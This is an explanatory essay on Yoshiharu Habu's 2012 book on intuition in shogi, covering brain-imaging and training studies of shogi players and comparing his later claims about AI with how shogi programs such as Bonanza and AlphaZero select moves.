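# Yoshiharu Habu's book Chokkanryoku (2012) on intuition, and its place in later arguments about AI

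## The 2012 book and its account of intuition

Shogi is a Japanese board game related to chess. Two players on a nine-by-nine board each try to trap the other's king. Unlike in chess, players keep the pieces they capture and may later return them to the board as their own, so the number of possible moves tends to grow as the game goes on. Full-time professionals compete for a handful of major titles, and Yoshiharu Habu, born in 1970, has won more of these than anyone else. According to a career profile published by Keidanren, the Japanese business federation, he turned professional in 1985 while still in junior high school and in 1996 became the first player to hold all seven titles at once. In July 2012 he won his 81st title, passing Yasuharu Oyama's record.

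Habu published 直感力 (*Chokkanryoku*, "the power of intuition") in 2012, the year of that record, in PHP Shinsho, PHP Institute's series of short books for general readers. PHP issued a re-edited, 231-page pocket paperback, *直感力* (2020), in December 2020. In its summary of this edition, PHP claims that nine in ten intuitions are right, offers readers Habu's way of improving their intuition, and ends with a slogan that plays on a Bruce Lee line, "Don't think, have a flash." In a list for the fortieth anniversary of its paperbacks, PHP places the book among titles on thinking and working life, such as Konosuke Matsushita's advice to company employees. The book is intended for people with decisions to make, including those who have never played shogi.

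Habu had spoken about intuition years before 直感力. In August 2006 he told a student newspaper, in the interview Gakusei Shinbun's *Yoshiharu Habu*, that he hoped to find the right answer without thinking too much, and to hone his intuition for that purpose. PHP, which published 直感力, had also published Habu's *才能とは続けられること* (2012) ("Talent is being able to keep going") in February of the same year. That book is 125 pages long and based on an NHK television interview. Habu talks about intuition there too, so a remark of his "from 2012" may come from either book.

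### A choice made in under a second

In his essay *Intuition is Important, But It Must Be Verbalized*, Kazuki Shibata, a designer who co-founded the software company microCMS, quotes two passages in English from a book by Habu. Shibata calls the book "Intuition"; it is evidently 直感力. In one passage, Habu describes a choice made in less than a second. Habu says people can still properly explain why they made such a choice, because it is "not a random or blind choice" but grows out of what they have built up over time.

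Intuition's speed fits with its source in experience, because a player who has met a type of position many hundreds of times need not work out from nothing which moves to consider. The claim that people can explain their intuitions is harder to support. Shibata reasons that if intuition grows from experience, it has a basis within the person, who can therefore put that basis into words. But people can gain a skill from experience without being able to describe it. Most people recognise a friend's face through long acquaintance and could not say which features they go by.

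Habu is probably right about the weaker claim that a player can explain why a move is good, which is different from reporting what brought it to mind. A professional who has just moved his king one square to the side can say that a dropped bishop would otherwise have attacked king and rook together. Anyone can set up the position and check whether the threat was real. But the player's own word is weak evidence that the threat made him think of the move.

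Shibata wants to apply the lesson to business, where he points out that people have far more time than a shogi player to look for the reasons behind a feeling. But a founder who explains a hunch about users can't check the explanation on a board, as a shogi player can, so the extra time may only make his story more fluent.

### Two words pronounced *chokkan*

Japanese has two words pronounced *chokkan*. Both begin with 直 ("direct"), but 直感, the one in Habu's title, ends with the character for feeling, while 直観 ends with a character for seeing or viewing. The research institute RIKEN, which had run a brain-imaging study of shogi professionals, distinguished the two words at the start of a 2011 RIKEN NEWS article, *直観をつかさどる脳の神秘* ("The mystery of the brain that governs intuition"). According to the article, 直感 is a flash out of nowhere, which can happen to anybody and is largely a matter of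 chance. 直観 may look like a flash, but it rests on calm analysis of the situation and logical thought, and it requires a certain level of knowledge and experience.

By RIKEN's distinction, Habu's title uses the wrong character. He describes a choice that grows out of what a person has built up and for which they can give reasons, which is 直観. PHP's slogan is closer to the other sense, a flash that comes to people who stop thinking. Habu's own passage is a better guide to what he meant than the slogan.

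The spelling may not reveal much about what a writer means, because Japanese writers do not strictly distinguish 直感 from 直観. Even the RIKEN article uses 直感 in a caption about the professionals' trained ability to find the best move, where the main text would use 直観. Habu uses 直観 in his 2017 book on artificial intelligence. That spelling fits the meaning he had already given the word in 2012, so the change alone does not show that he had changed his mind.

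### What a player builds up, and from what

The phrase "what one has built up" leaves open how a player should build it up. According to Waseda University, Habu told students in a lecture that hard work matters more than natural talent in shogi, and that many young people with a feel for the game never become professionals.

Much of the hard work is studying past games. Habu described how he did this in *情報化の時代に* ("In the age of information"), a June 2012 column for the magazine of the Information Processing Society of Japan, published a few months before 直感力 came out (Habu, 2012). He used a database of about 80,000 games, which he could search by player, opening or date, and looked mostly at recent ones. He writes that quantity helps because having more games on a question makes it easier to grasp the whole picture, and because sorting what one needs from what one does not can put one's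 thoughts in order.

The column also contains a warning relevant to intuition. Many shogi positions look alike, but moving one pawn by one square can change the situation entirely, and Habu admits that such similar positions often muddle his memory. He is glad of the database partly because it keeps the exact position for him. Intuition trained on past positions has the same weakness as the memory it draws on. A player can recognize a position that seems familiar, immediately think of the right move for the earlier position, and miss the one pawn that makes that move wrong. This error comes from experience, and a more experienced player has more similar positions to confuse.

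Nobody can study 80,000 games, so a player has to choose among them. In *才能とは続けられること*, Habu says intuition guides that choice. *PDCA日記 Vol. 1,288「選ぶより捨てる方が難しい」* (Mr. PDCA, 2023), a blogger's diary entry, quotes him as saying that he looks quickly at a game record and judges by intuition whether to take it in, and that how one discards information matters more than how one chooses it.

Together, the column and the February book describe a loop in which game records train a player's intuition, and his intuition decides which records he studies. This can make him efficient, but it can also preserve flaws in his taste, since he will tend to skip the games that would have exposed them. Habu does not raise this problem in the column, but he tells a story there that illustrates the remedy. Once he had the database, he went back to the games of Kozo Masuda, a great player of the post-war decades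 who had made originality his motto. A student who kept to recent games and current taste would not have looked at them. Habu was shocked to find a modern sense of speed in games from the 1940s and 1950s. He reckons that Masuda was thirty or forty years ahead, and that nobody at the time could tell what he was doing.

Habu's other passage in Shibata's essay is about the criteria people use to make judgments. He writes that focusing on short-term results, or relying only on data and information-gathering, is probably not enough. He does not tell readers to ignore these things, but says they affect one's standards of judgment anyway, so one has to limit their influence deliberately. For example, a shogi player who has lost twice with an opening will begin to feel that the opening is bad. That feeling comes as quickly and seems as certain as a sound judgment, even though the opening may have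 had nothing to do with the losses. Habu thus accepts that intuition can go wrong, and he attributes the error to the information and experience that shaped it. Consistent with this, he advises at the end of the column that, with so much information available, the test is how well a player can analyze the data in their own way and reduce it to what is essential.

### Reading and overall judgment

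Intuition is one of three abilities that Habu has written and spoken about. The second, reading (*yomi*), means working out move by move what follows from a candidate move. The third, overall judgment (*taikyokukan*, 大局観), is a sense of the whole position. The Japanese term ends in the same "viewing" character as 直観 (intuition) and is the title of a separate book by Habu. Roughly, a player uses intuition to see at once which few moves deserve attention, reads out the consequences of each, and uses overall judgment to choose a direction, compare where the moves lead, and decide when to stop reading.

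Habu gave his fullest plain account of how reading works together with the wider view in a short talk at TEDxTokyo. The basic unit of reading is three moves: I do this, the other side answers, I do that. Habu says the middle move is easy to get wrong. His example is a seller who plans to cut the price, expects the customer to be pleased, and counts on closing the deal. The seller has put himself in the customer's place but kept his own values, while the customer may care more about quality, continuity, or an old relationship. If the middle move is wrong, reading dozens or hundreds of moves beyond it is of little use. Players call this mistake *katte-yomi*, reading to suit oneself.

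Reading ahead is rarely enough to choose a move, because the possible lines multiply exponentially. When it is not enough, Habu takes a bird's-eye view of the position. He may trace how it came about and ask where it is heading, or he may settle on a rough plan and ignore the lines that do not fit it. This view also helps a player avoid a slow defeat. If he senses that the safe-looking move leads to a position that will take a long time to lose but offers no chance of winning, he can choose a riskier move while one is still available.

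Habu insists that the rough view is not enough. A map can get you to the right district of Tokyo, but to reach the hall you still have to walk, take the lift and get each step right. He compares feeling and step-by-step logic to the two wheels of a cart, and says the logic supporting an intuitive leap is as important as the leap itself.

PHP's figure of nine in ten, taken at face value, supports the same conclusion. If a player's first idea is right nine times in ten and the misses are independent, the chance that ten first ideas in a row are all right is 0.9^10, or about 35%. Over fifty moves, roughly one player's share of a full game, it is about half a percent. The independence assumption is crude, since misses surely cluster in difficult positions, and PHP doesn't say whether "right" means the best move or only a decent one. Still, a player with time on his clock would be unwise to follow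 the advice not to think.

### What it saves to drop moves

An illustrative calculation, using figures from Habu's 2017 book rather than from 直感力, shows why a player cannot read every line. If a position has about 80 legal moves, the number Shibata also gives, and every later position has 80 as well, there are 80^10 lines ten moves ahead, counting both sides' moves. If the player drops nine moves in ten at each turn, eight remain, which gives 8^10 lines. If he keeps only three candidates, there are 3^10. The last column is based on the generous assumption that he can read a ten-move line in one second.

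| Moves kept at each turn | Lines ten moves deep | Time at one line a second |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | about 10^19 | about 340 billion years |
| 8 | about 10^9 | about 34 years |
| 3 | 59,049 | about 16 hours |

Because the cut applies at every turn, dropping 90% of the moves reduces the work by a factor of ten billion over ten turns. Even three candidates at each turn are too many to read in full, since the Meijin title match, with the longest time allowance in shogi, gives each player nine hours for the entire game. A player who picks three moves by intuition must therefore keep using intuition as he reads, often to choose a single reply at a time, and must at some point stop and trust his impression of where the line has led. If he drops a good move at any of those turns, he also loses everything beyond it, and no amount of careful reading among the remaining moves will bring it back.

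### Computers in 2012

Neither passage in Shibata's essay concerns computers. In his June column, Habu discusses the computer only as a way to store and look up games, and does not mention programs that play. Players had begun to work out new ideas so thoroughly in private that some were settled before anyone tried them in an official game, and he worried that later students would not find the reasoning in the game records.

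Shogi programs were already strong by then, and they chose moves differently from how Habu describes. Such a program has two main parts, search and an evaluation function. Search examines possible continuations, as a player does when reading ahead. It cannot reach the end of the game, so it stops at some depth, where the evaluation function scores how good each position is for one side. The program then works backwards, assuming that each side picks what is best for itself. For example, move A might lead to +300 after one reply and −200 after another, while move B leads to at least +50 after any reply. The opponent would answer A with the second reply, so A is worth −200 and the program plays B.

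In the example, once the program has found that B is worth 50 and that one reply brings A down to −200, it can ignore all other replies to A, because none of them could make A the better choice. Programmers call this shortcut alpha-beta pruning. At its theoretical best, it cuts a ten-move search with 80 moves a turn from 10^19 final positions to about 6.6 billion, the same order of magnitude as a player's search after dropping nine moves in ten. The player drops moves that look wrong to him and may be mistaken, but the program drops only moves that cannot change its answer, so its mistakes come from the scores and the depth at which it stops.

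Kunihito Hoki, a chemist, built his program Bonanza in this way and released it for free in June 2005. His 2008 slides, *ゲーム木探索の最適制御* ("Optimal control of game-tree search"), describe its approach as full-width search, which considers every legal move and reads broadly but not deeply. He took the method from computer chess and adapted techniques from his own work on controlling chemical reactions to score positions. Hoki puts the number of possible games at 10^120 for chess and 10^220 for shogi. Brute-force search with a simple evaluation function had been enough to beat people at chess, but he rated shogi programs somewhat above amateur fifth dan, the level of strong club players but not professionals. Bonanza had nonetheless won the world computer championship in 2006, and in March 2007 it gave Akira Watanabe, then holder of the Ryuo title, a hard game.

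The gap between programs and professionals closed quickly after that. In January 2012 Bonkras, a program built on Bonanza, beat Kunio Yonenaga, a retired player and former Meijin. In March 2013, a few months after 直感力 was published, the program Ponanza beat Shin'ichi Sato, the first active player from the main professional ranks to lose a public game to a computer on even terms.

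## What studies of shogi players show about intuition

To test Habu's claim that experience forms intuition, researchers have interviewed Habu, compared players of different strength, scanned the brains of professionals, and taught a simplified game to students who had never played. Only the training study followed the same people as they practised.

### Habu as a research subject

Takeshi Ito of the University of Electro-Communications and Hitoshi Matsubara of Future University Hakodate published their interview with Habu in June 2004, eight years before *Chokkanryoku*. They already knew that stronger and weaker players perceive positions differently, but could not explain how the best players perform so well. *The thought and cognition on the verbal data of Shogi experts* (2004) treats Habu's answers as data and reports new findings about how he thinks, perceives positions and learns. It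 appeared as a technical report in a series without peer review.

The interview and the book both rest on Habu's word, so the interview can't independently confirm the book. It also includes no weaker player for comparison, so we can't tell what makes Habu strong from habits he just happens to have. If a move comes to his mind without intermediate steps, he has none to describe.

According to RIKEN's *The Connections between Shogi and Brain Science*, one advantage of studying shogi players is that they can explain which moves they were thinking about, and other professionals can verify the explanation. But those professionals can verify only that the moves make sense, not what brought them to mind.

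Habu may also be unusual among professionals. *Comparison between Cognitive Processes of Top-Class Shogi Players* (Ito and Matsubara, 2003) tested four top professionals on memory and on choosing the next move. Their eye movements and the way they rebuilt positions from memory suggest that they took in a position in much the same way, but they differed considerably in how they read ahead and which criteria they relied on. Habu's account of seeing a position is therefore more likely to hold for other professionals than his account of reading ahead.

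### What stronger players do differently

Psychologists had found that strong chess players remember positions well because they store groups of pieces, called chunks, as single units. Ito, Matsubara and Grimbergen (2002), in *Cognitive Science Approach to Shogi Playing Processes (1)*, repeated the chess experiments in shogi, with and without a time limit, and got nearly the same result. Stronger players recalled more, in larger chunks. This suggests how experience could speed up perception, though remembering a position is not the same as choosing a move.

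*Changes in Cognitive Processes upon Learning Mini-Shogi* (Ito, Takano and colleagues, 2012) summarizes a later comparison of players solving next-move problems. Experts and beginners both thought briefly and came up with only a few candidate moves, while club players thought for longer and came up with many. A short list of candidates is therefore not in itself a sign of intuition, because a beginner's list is short when he sees little, while an expert has already dropped the other moves. The experts differed from the beginners in how quickly they took in the position and how deeply they read ahead.

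### One second in the scanner

RIKEN began a shogi project in 2007 with the Japan Shogi Association and Fujitsu. A team led by the neuroscientist Keiji Tanaka published the project's first paper in *Science* in January 2011, with Xiaohong Wan as first author. The team used functional MRI, which measures brain activity indirectly by detecting changes in blood oxygen.

In one experiment, players saw pictures for 0.2 seconds each. According to RIKEN NEWS, opening and endgame positions from real shogi games activated the precuneus, an area towards the back of the brain involved in spatial vision, but only in professionals. Randomly arranged shogi pieces, chess positions, faces and landscapes did not have this effect.

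The main experiment tested how 17 professionals and 17 strong amateurs ranked second to fourth dan chose moves (Wan, Cheng and Tanaka, 2016, *The Neural System of Postdecision Evaluation in Rostral Frontal Cortex during Problem-solving*). Professionals composed 180 new checkmate problems, each needing 7 to 15 moves to solve. The board appeared for one second, and the player then had two seconds to pick the first move of the solution from four options, one of which was "don't know". In a control task, the board held only the opponent's pieces and the player just had to find the king.

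During the one-second problems, the professionals showed activity in the head of the caudate nucleus, a structure deep in the brain that researchers had associated mainly with movement. They did not show this activity during the control task. RIKEN's *Researchers uncover neural origins of expert intuition* (2011) reports no significant activity there in amateurs. The neuroscientist Christof Koch, in Scientific American's *Intuition May Reveal Where Expertise Resides in the Brain*, describes the amateurs' response as weaker and less reliable. The two accounts are compatible, because a weak response can easily fall short of statistical significance in 17 people. Professionals with more caudate activity solved more problems.

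When professionals had up to eight seconds, the team found activity only in the cortex, the brain's outer layer. The 30 problems in this set were drawn from those the same player had just got wrong. The caudate could therefore have been inactive because the player had more time or because his intuition had already failed on these problems, so the comparison does not cleanly separate intuition from reading.

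Wan and colleagues later found in the same experiments that several brain areas, most of them towards the front, became active only after a player had answered, although nobody had told him whether he was right and he was already busy with an unrelated task. The activity tended to be stronger when he was less sure of his answer. The same areas responded more strongly when another 17 amateurs deliberately reconsidered a problem. The researchers suggest that these areas are used to monitor doubt and look for alternatives. That would fit Habu's view that a player needs logic as well as intuition, though brain activity is only indirect evidence of a thought process.

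None of this shows that practice produced the professionals' brain activity. Tanaka believes it did, and points out that most professionals trained three or four hours a day for about ten years when they were young, a total of between 11,000 and 15,000 hours. But Japan had only 161 professionals at the time, and the children who lasted may have been those whose brains suited the game from the start. According to Medical Xpress' *Game of Japanese chess reveals how experts develop their capacity for rapid* (2013), a text supplied by RIKEN, the 2011 study left this question open.

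### Fifteen weeks of mini-shogi

To answer it, Tanaka's group studied students with no experience of shogi. Twenty began and one dropped out, which probably explains why some accounts give 20 participants and others 19. For 15 weeks they learned mini-shogi, which uses a five-by-five board and takes about 30 moves a game, compared with 120 in full shogi. They could practise against a strong program or play online, and there was a tournament with prizes at the end. They practised for about 40 minutes a day on average, and Scientific American reports that each student's total was between 37 and 107 hours.

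The team scanned the participants in weeks two to three and again in weeks 14 to 15. Each time, the participants had two seconds to look at each of 180 easy problems and three seconds to answer. Only 20 problems appeared in both scans, so remembering old answers could not have helped much.

The students became better at choosing moves quickly. Activity in the head of the caudate grew during training, while activity in the cortex was already present at the first scan and did not change. This is the best evidence for Habu's claim because it shows the same people improving at quick move choice with practice. Ito and colleagues also report how the students differed from one another. The ranges below are 95% confidence intervals, calculated with the standard formula for 19 people.

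| What goes together | Correlation | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Early accuracy and final accuracy | 0.66 | 0.29 to 0.86 |
| Growth in caudate activity and final accuracy | 0.47 | 0.02 to 0.76 |
| Size of caudate and early accuracy | 0.50 | 0.06 to 0.78 |
| Size of caudate and final accuracy | 0.44 | −0.01 to 0.75 |

The link between caudate activity and accuracy could be strong or close to zero. Ito and colleagues suggest that everyone can learn regardless of caudate size, since size was only weakly related to final accuracy. But with 19 people, correlations of 0.50 and 0.44 are practically the same, so the data do not show that size stopped mattering. Students who did well in the first scan also tended to do well in the last. Some of that may be talent and some a quick start, since they had already practised for two weeks before the first scan.

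Ito and colleagues also asked the students to think aloud over 11 harder problems with no time limit, and analysed the six students with the best recordings. The three who had done well in the tournament cut their average thinking time during training from 137 seconds to 89. They read no further ahead (2.9 moves, compared with 3.2 at the start), so they seem to have become quicker by seeing the position faster. The averages for all six imply that the other three slowed down, from about 138 seconds to 211. Groups of three are too small to explain the difference.

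At the start, accuracy on these slow problems was unrelated to accuracy on the quick ones in the scanner (a correlation of −0.17). By the end, the two were strongly correlated (0.82). Ito and colleagues suggest that intuition and careful thought influence each other, as Habu would expect. If the figures come from the same six people, as seems likely, they are only weak evidence for this.

It is unclear whether the caudate produces the intuitive move. Koch points out that the direct test would be to block it and see whether players can still choose moves quickly, but that there is no safe way to do this in people. In a RIKEN article on the 2011 study, Tanaka called for experiments on other primates.

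Later studies of experts add detail about speed and skill but do not follow anyone through training. Nakatani and Yamaguchi (2014), in *Quick concurrent responses to global and local cognitive information underlie intuitive understanding*, found that a frontal brain area in expert shogi players responded within 200 milliseconds to positions from games but not to random ones. That is fast enough to register whether a position makes sense before a player could start reading ahead. In chess, Chassy, Lahaye and colleagues (2023), in *Intuition in chess*, had 63 players, from candidate masters to world-class, evaluate positions as a whole, a task closer to what Habu calls overall judgment than to picking a move. Skill accounted for 44% of the variance in their errors.

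### When to trust an expert's intuition

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, sets out when people should trust an expert's intuition. Kahneman was known for his work on errors of judgment, and Klein for studying experts such as fire commanders, who often make good decisions fast, but they agreed on two conditions. The environment must be regular, so that cues a person can notice are reliably linked to what happens next. The person must also have practiced in it for a long time, with quick and clear feedback. They warned that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether these conditions hold.

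Shogi meets both conditions unusually well. The rules stay the same, both players see the whole board, and there are no dice. A player knows the result the same day and can go over the game with his opponent. The students learning mini-shogi got even quicker feedback, because their program could score a position and offer hints.

Some parts of shogi give players better feedback than others. Players can check whether a checkmate works, but an opening plan may contribute to a loss 80 moves later, along with a dozen other causes. The RIKEN experiments on move choice used checkmate problems, where feedback is best, so they provide less evidence about the long-range judgments for which Habu relies on his view of the whole position.

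Much of business offers slower feedback and less repetition than shogi. A manager who hires someone may wait two years to learn whether it was a good choice, and will never learn how the rejected candidates would have done. A founder may launch three products in a lifetime, each in a different market. Such practice can make people more confident without making them more accurate.

Some jobs are closer to shogi. RIKEN NEWS mentions the veteran engineer whose adjustments fix a machine, although nobody quite knows why. Machines of one type tend to fail in similar ways, and the engineer finds out at once whether the repair worked. Fujitsu joined the shogi project partly because it hoped to learn how skilled engineers keep large computer systems running.

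Tanaka told RIKEN NEWS that a shogi professional's intuition does not transfer directly even to chess or go. A reader of 直感力 might learn a way of practising from Habu, but would still have to build up experience in their own field, and that would work only if the field gives usable feedback.

Brain scans do not avoid this problem. *Dissociated Neural Processing for Decisions in Managers and Non-Managers* (2012) reports more activity in the head of the caudate in managers than in non-managers during a decision task. This activity does not show that the managers made good decisions, so it is not enough to conclude that they have something like a shogi professional's intuition. Researchers have also connected intuition with the orbitofrontal cortex, behind the eyes. *Pathfinding* (2025) describes experiments in which the early activity was in this area when people judged at a glance whether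 things belonged together.

### How often a first idea is right

These experiments don't support PHP's claim that nine in ten intuitions are right. The nearest figure is the professionals' average of about 70% on the one-second problems, and some of their correct answers may have been guesses. If they always guessed among the three moves on offer when they didn't see the answer, they would get a third of those problems right, and a score of 70% would mean they had seen the answer in about 55% of all the problems. They could also choose "don't know", so the true figure is probably between 55% and 70%.

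That doesn't refute PHP either. The problems were meant to challenge even professionals, and each had only one correct answer. Many positions in an ordinary game are easier, and several moves may be good enough. But a player in a game has no list of options to jog his memory. According to RIKEN NEWS, research on chess in the 1940s found that world-class players tended to think of the best move early on, though not necessarily first.

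In a fair test, professionals would look at ordinary positions from games and give the first move that came to mind, before they had time to read ahead. Researchers would compare each move with the choice of a much stronger program, having decided beforehand how much worse a move could be and still count as right. With a loose enough standard, the figure of nine in ten might well be too low.

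## Habu's later arguments about what machines lack

In 1996 a shogi yearbook asked professionals when a computer would beat one of them. Kunio Yonenaga, Hifumi Kato and Satoshi Murayama said it would never happen, and Keiichi Sanada said it would take another hundred years. Masataka Goda thought it would happen eventually, but that computers could not surpass people. Habu answered "2015". He tells the story at the start of his 2017 book *人工知能の核心* ("The core of artificial intelligence"). Ino (2023) quotes the book at length in *AI／ロボットの倫理と哲学* ("The ethics and philosophy of AI and robots").

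Whether Habu's date of 2015 was too late or too early depends on which professional a program had to beat. By the survey's wording, it was two or three years too late, since Yonenaga lost to a program in 2012 and Shin'ichi Sato lost to one in 2013. It was two years too early if the program had to beat the reigning Meijin. In spring 2017 Ponanza won both games of a match against Amahiko Sato, who had taken the Meijin title from Habu the year before. The professional Kazuki Kimura explained in a lecture that each side had five hours because three seemed short and six would have tired a person out. According to JapanesePod101's *Advanced Audio Blog S7 15*, a lesson for learners of Japanese, Amahiko Sato had borrowed Ponanza beforehand and played it more than 150 times, but had hardly won a game.

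Habu's forecast was by far the best of these, but it was only a date, so it doesn't show what he thought a machine would need to win.

His reasoning dates from after 2015, when the broadcaster NHK began planning a programme in which he would explore artificial intelligence. At the first meeting, the executive producer asked whether he could beat it. Habu replied that shogi programs were then like the sprinter Usain Bolt, whom one might beat with luck, but that within a few years they would be like Formula One cars, which nobody would think of racing. NHK broadcast the programme in May 2016, and the book grew out of it. In the book, Habu accepts that people will lose and is more interested in how differently people and programs choose their moves.

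### The argument of the 2017 book

Habu starts with the claim that the most important thing for becoming strong at shogi is to recognise bad moves instantly, which players learn to do through experience in real games. He calls ruling out bad moves "subtraction", and suggests it may matter more in shogi than in other games because the player to move would very often do best to pass. Passing is not allowed, so many legal moves must make a good position worse.

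As in Habu's earlier account, players rule out moves using intuition, reading and overall judgment. Here he adds the sense of beauty, which he puts at the core of the whole selection. He thinks that whether someone finds well-shaped moves beautiful is an important sign of talent, and he notes that the shapes players find beautiful tend to be familiar ones, close to the basic forms.

Habu describes a program as one that reads ahead with enormous computing power and then uses its evaluation function to pick the best move. It lacks the step in which a player narrows the moves down to "roughly this", and it seems to have nothing that corresponds to the sense of beauty. Habu connects this with fear. He suspects that a survival instinct makes people rule out dangerous choices without noticing, and that this habit gives them blind spots. A program has no fear, so it will play moves that people had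 not thought of.

The last step of this argument is weak. Fear could explain why people overlook certain good moves, but it doesn't follow that a machine without fear can't narrow its choices. It might learn from the results of many games which moves usually turn out badly, without fearing a loss. Whether programs do narrow their choices has to be settled separately, by looking at how they work.

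Habu does not conclude from the missing step that people play better. He would rather players learned from the programs' methods, and perhaps even gained a new sense of beauty from them, than kept testing who wins. He also says that the truly frightening moment may come when artificial intelligence does feel fear, because people would no longer be able to understand it.

### How much of this was already there in 2012

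| Point | Up to 2012 | 2017 book | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of intuition | What a person has built up over time (*直感力*) | Experience from real games | Carried over |
| Discarding | How one discards matters more than how one chooses, said of game records (*才能とは続けられること*) | Recognising bad moves at once matters most | Carried over, now applied to moves |
| Sense of beauty | Not in the passages Shibata quotes from *直感力* | Core of the whole selection | New |
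| Fear | Not in those passages | Source of human blind spots, absent in programs | New |
| Computers | A way to store and look up games (Habu's June 2012 column) | Players that search hugely and then score | New |

Habu's account of people thus changed little. In the 2017 book, he mostly names whatever guides the discarding, but his comparison with machines is new. Readers who see *直感力* as an early warning about the limits of artificial intelligence are attributing the later book's argument to it.

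The 2012 account may even support the opposite conclusion. If intuition develops from long experience with positions, a machine that learned from enough positions might acquire something that serves the same purpose. Go programs had done this by the time the 2017 book came out.

### Do programs lack the narrowing step?

Programmers had tried to build this step long before. Matsubara recounts in *プロ棋士対コンピュータ将棋* ("Professional players versus computer shogi") that early chess programs were meant to copy the way people pick a few promising moves by intuition. Programmers wrote chess knowledge into them for this purpose. The programs played badly because the knowledge was incomplete and the right move was often missing from the list of candidates. Strong players know at a glance that a move is wrong, but nobody managed to write down enough of what they know.

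Full-width search, the method Bonanza used, avoids the problem because it discards no moves at the outset. Hoki gives an example of how much computation this takes. In one middlegame position, professionals had looked at three moves. Bonanza examined about 100 million positions and spent more than 60% of that effort on three other moves, including 43% on a rook move. It then chose a pawn drop, which was one of the professionals' three moves. Habu's description fits Bonanza very well.

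Yet even Bonanza's scoring reflected something like a human feeling for shape. Hoki tuned about 10,000 numbers in its evaluation function on 60,000 game records, half of them from professionals, so that the program would choose the moves strong players had chosen. With the king castled on a particular square, a gold general next to it added 30 points, while one at the far end of the same row subtracted 150. For comparison, a pawn was worth 106. But the program applied this human taste when it scored a position, after its search had already reached it.

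AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, used such knowledge earlier. Its policy network gave each move in a position a probability before any search began. The network learned what makes a move look promising, first from human games and then from games against itself, so the developers did not have to write it down.

Shiba and Noda, in *将棋AIの進化と最前線* ("The evolution and frontier of shogi AI"), set out the rule by which shogi programs of this type decide where to search. At each position the program follows the move with the highest value of

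Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √(Σ N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a))

where:

- s is the position and a is the move under consideration;
- Q(s,a) is the estimated win rate after that move;
- P(s,a) is the probability the policy network gives the move;
- N(s,a) is how often the search has tried the move so far, and Σ N(s,b) is the total for all moves b in the position;
- c is a constant that sets how much weight the second term gets.

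The program follows these choices until it reaches a position it has not yet examined. It then gets the network's estimates for that position, uses the new win rate to update Q for the moves that led there, and starts again from the top of the search tree.

For example, two untried moves might have P = 0.6 and P = 0.01 and start with the same Q. If c is 1 and the program has tried one other move once, the square root is 1, so the second term is 0.6 for the likely move and 0.01 for the unlikely one. The program therefore tries the likely move. Each try increases the denominator for that move only, and its advantage is gone after 59 tries, when 0.6/(1 + N) has fallen to 0.01. If the likely move also turns out to have a win rate 0.2 higher than the program assumes for the unlikely one, the program tries the unlikely move only after roughly 500 tries.

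This is a numerical version of narrowing to "roughly this", with one useful difference. The square root keeps growing during the search, so a move the network rated poorly will still be tried if the search runs long enough, whereas a player may never return to a dismissed move.

### AlphaZero and the programs that followed

DeepMind's AlphaZero, introduced at the end of 2017, the year of Habu's book, brought this method to shogi. It started with random moves, knowing only the rules, and learned by playing against itself. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018), in *AlphaZero*, report that it trained for about 12 hours on shogi and then won 91.2% of its games against Elmo, the 2017 computer champion. In chess, it examined about 60,000 positions a second, while its opponent Stockfish examined about 60 million. They estimate that a human grandmaster considers hundreds of moves per decision, AlphaZero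 tens of thousands and conventional engines tens of millions.

These figures partly support Habu's contrast. AlphaZero narrowed its search far more than earlier programs did, and people narrow theirs perhaps a hundred times more again. But this is a difference of degree, and Habu had said that machines lacked the narrowing step altogether. His claim was about right for the leading shogi programs when he made it, but it was already wrong for Go programs.

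By 2025 the leading shogi programs were of two types, according to Shiba and Noda, whose own programs have been among them. One type, which includes dlshogi, runs on graphics processors and uses the rule above. Its neural network takes in the board as a stack of 104 black-and-white images, which show where each kind of piece stands and which captured pieces each side holds, and it outputs move probabilities and a win rate. These programs search slowly but evaluate positions accurately, and they have a reputation for strong openings. The other type, which includes Yaneuraou and Suisho, runs on ordinary processors and still uses alpha-beta search. Its evaluation function is a small neural network that outputs only a score. These programs evaluate each position less accurately but examine many more, and they are reputed to be strong in the endgame.

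So a program can play at the highest level with or without a policy network. Developers also use one type to train the other. They take positions from games between the fast programs, use a large network to estimate the win rate in each, and train the small network to give matching scores. A program with no policy network thereby gains some of the large network's ability to judge positions without search.

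Shiba and Noda compare search with a player's reading and the evaluation function with overall judgment. They name no counterpart to intuition, but the policy network is the obvious candidate. It can favour a move without feeling that the move is beautiful. But if beauty in shogi is mostly a matter of familiar good shapes, as Habu wrote, then a network that favours moves like those that did well in training does the same thing as a player's sense of beauty.

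### What Habu said of AlphaGo and AlphaZero

In October 2017, Habu explained that AlphaGo had learned by taking in game records as images, rather than by considering what each move meant (Anzai, Habu and Yamanishi 2017, *Society 5.0の鍵を握るAIと人の関係*). That is close to seeing at a glance, which fits poorly with the claim he had made in his book earlier that year.

Habu returned to the defeat of shogi players in *人間の未来AIの未来* ("The future of humans, the future of AI"; Yamanaka and Habu, 2018), a book of conversations with Shinya Yamanaka, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on stem cells. One chapter is about why players lost to AI, and another is about whether AI will come to rule people. In *思考の「ブラックボックス」* ("The 'black box' of thought"), the medical student Wu Yize reports their conclusion that AI could compose like Bach but not write a Haruki Murakami novel. In the listening test described there,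 most people found a human imitation of Bach more mechanical than the computer's. The conversation took place nearly five years before ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence of what current models can write.

For the publication of AlphaZero's full results in December 2018, Habu chose ten of its games against Elmo and commented on its style. He wrote that some moves, such as bringing the king to the centre of the board, went against shogi theory and seemed dangerous from a human perspective, yet the program stayed in control (Silver and colleagues). He concluded that the game held new possibilities.

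This fits what he had written about fear better than what he had written about narrowing. AlphaZero does narrow its moves, but it had never learned from people which ones to avoid. Fearlessness isn't the only possible explanation for a king in the centre, though. AlphaZero may have correctly evaluated the king as safe there, and a player who saw that might move his own king out without unusual courage. A network trained on human games would be a better test. It also has no fear, so if it kept its king at home as people do, it would have learned that habit from the games.

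In 2017 Habu had stressed familiar shapes, which a player can see in a single position, but by 2022 he meant something slightly different by beauty. In a conversation with Sota Fujii, the leading player of the next generation, he said that people find play beautiful when it flows consistently over time. A program picks the highest-rated move at each moment, so over ten or twenty moves he could not tell what its plan was. He considered this a strength, because the program isn't tied to its past decisions, but he did not find it beautiful.

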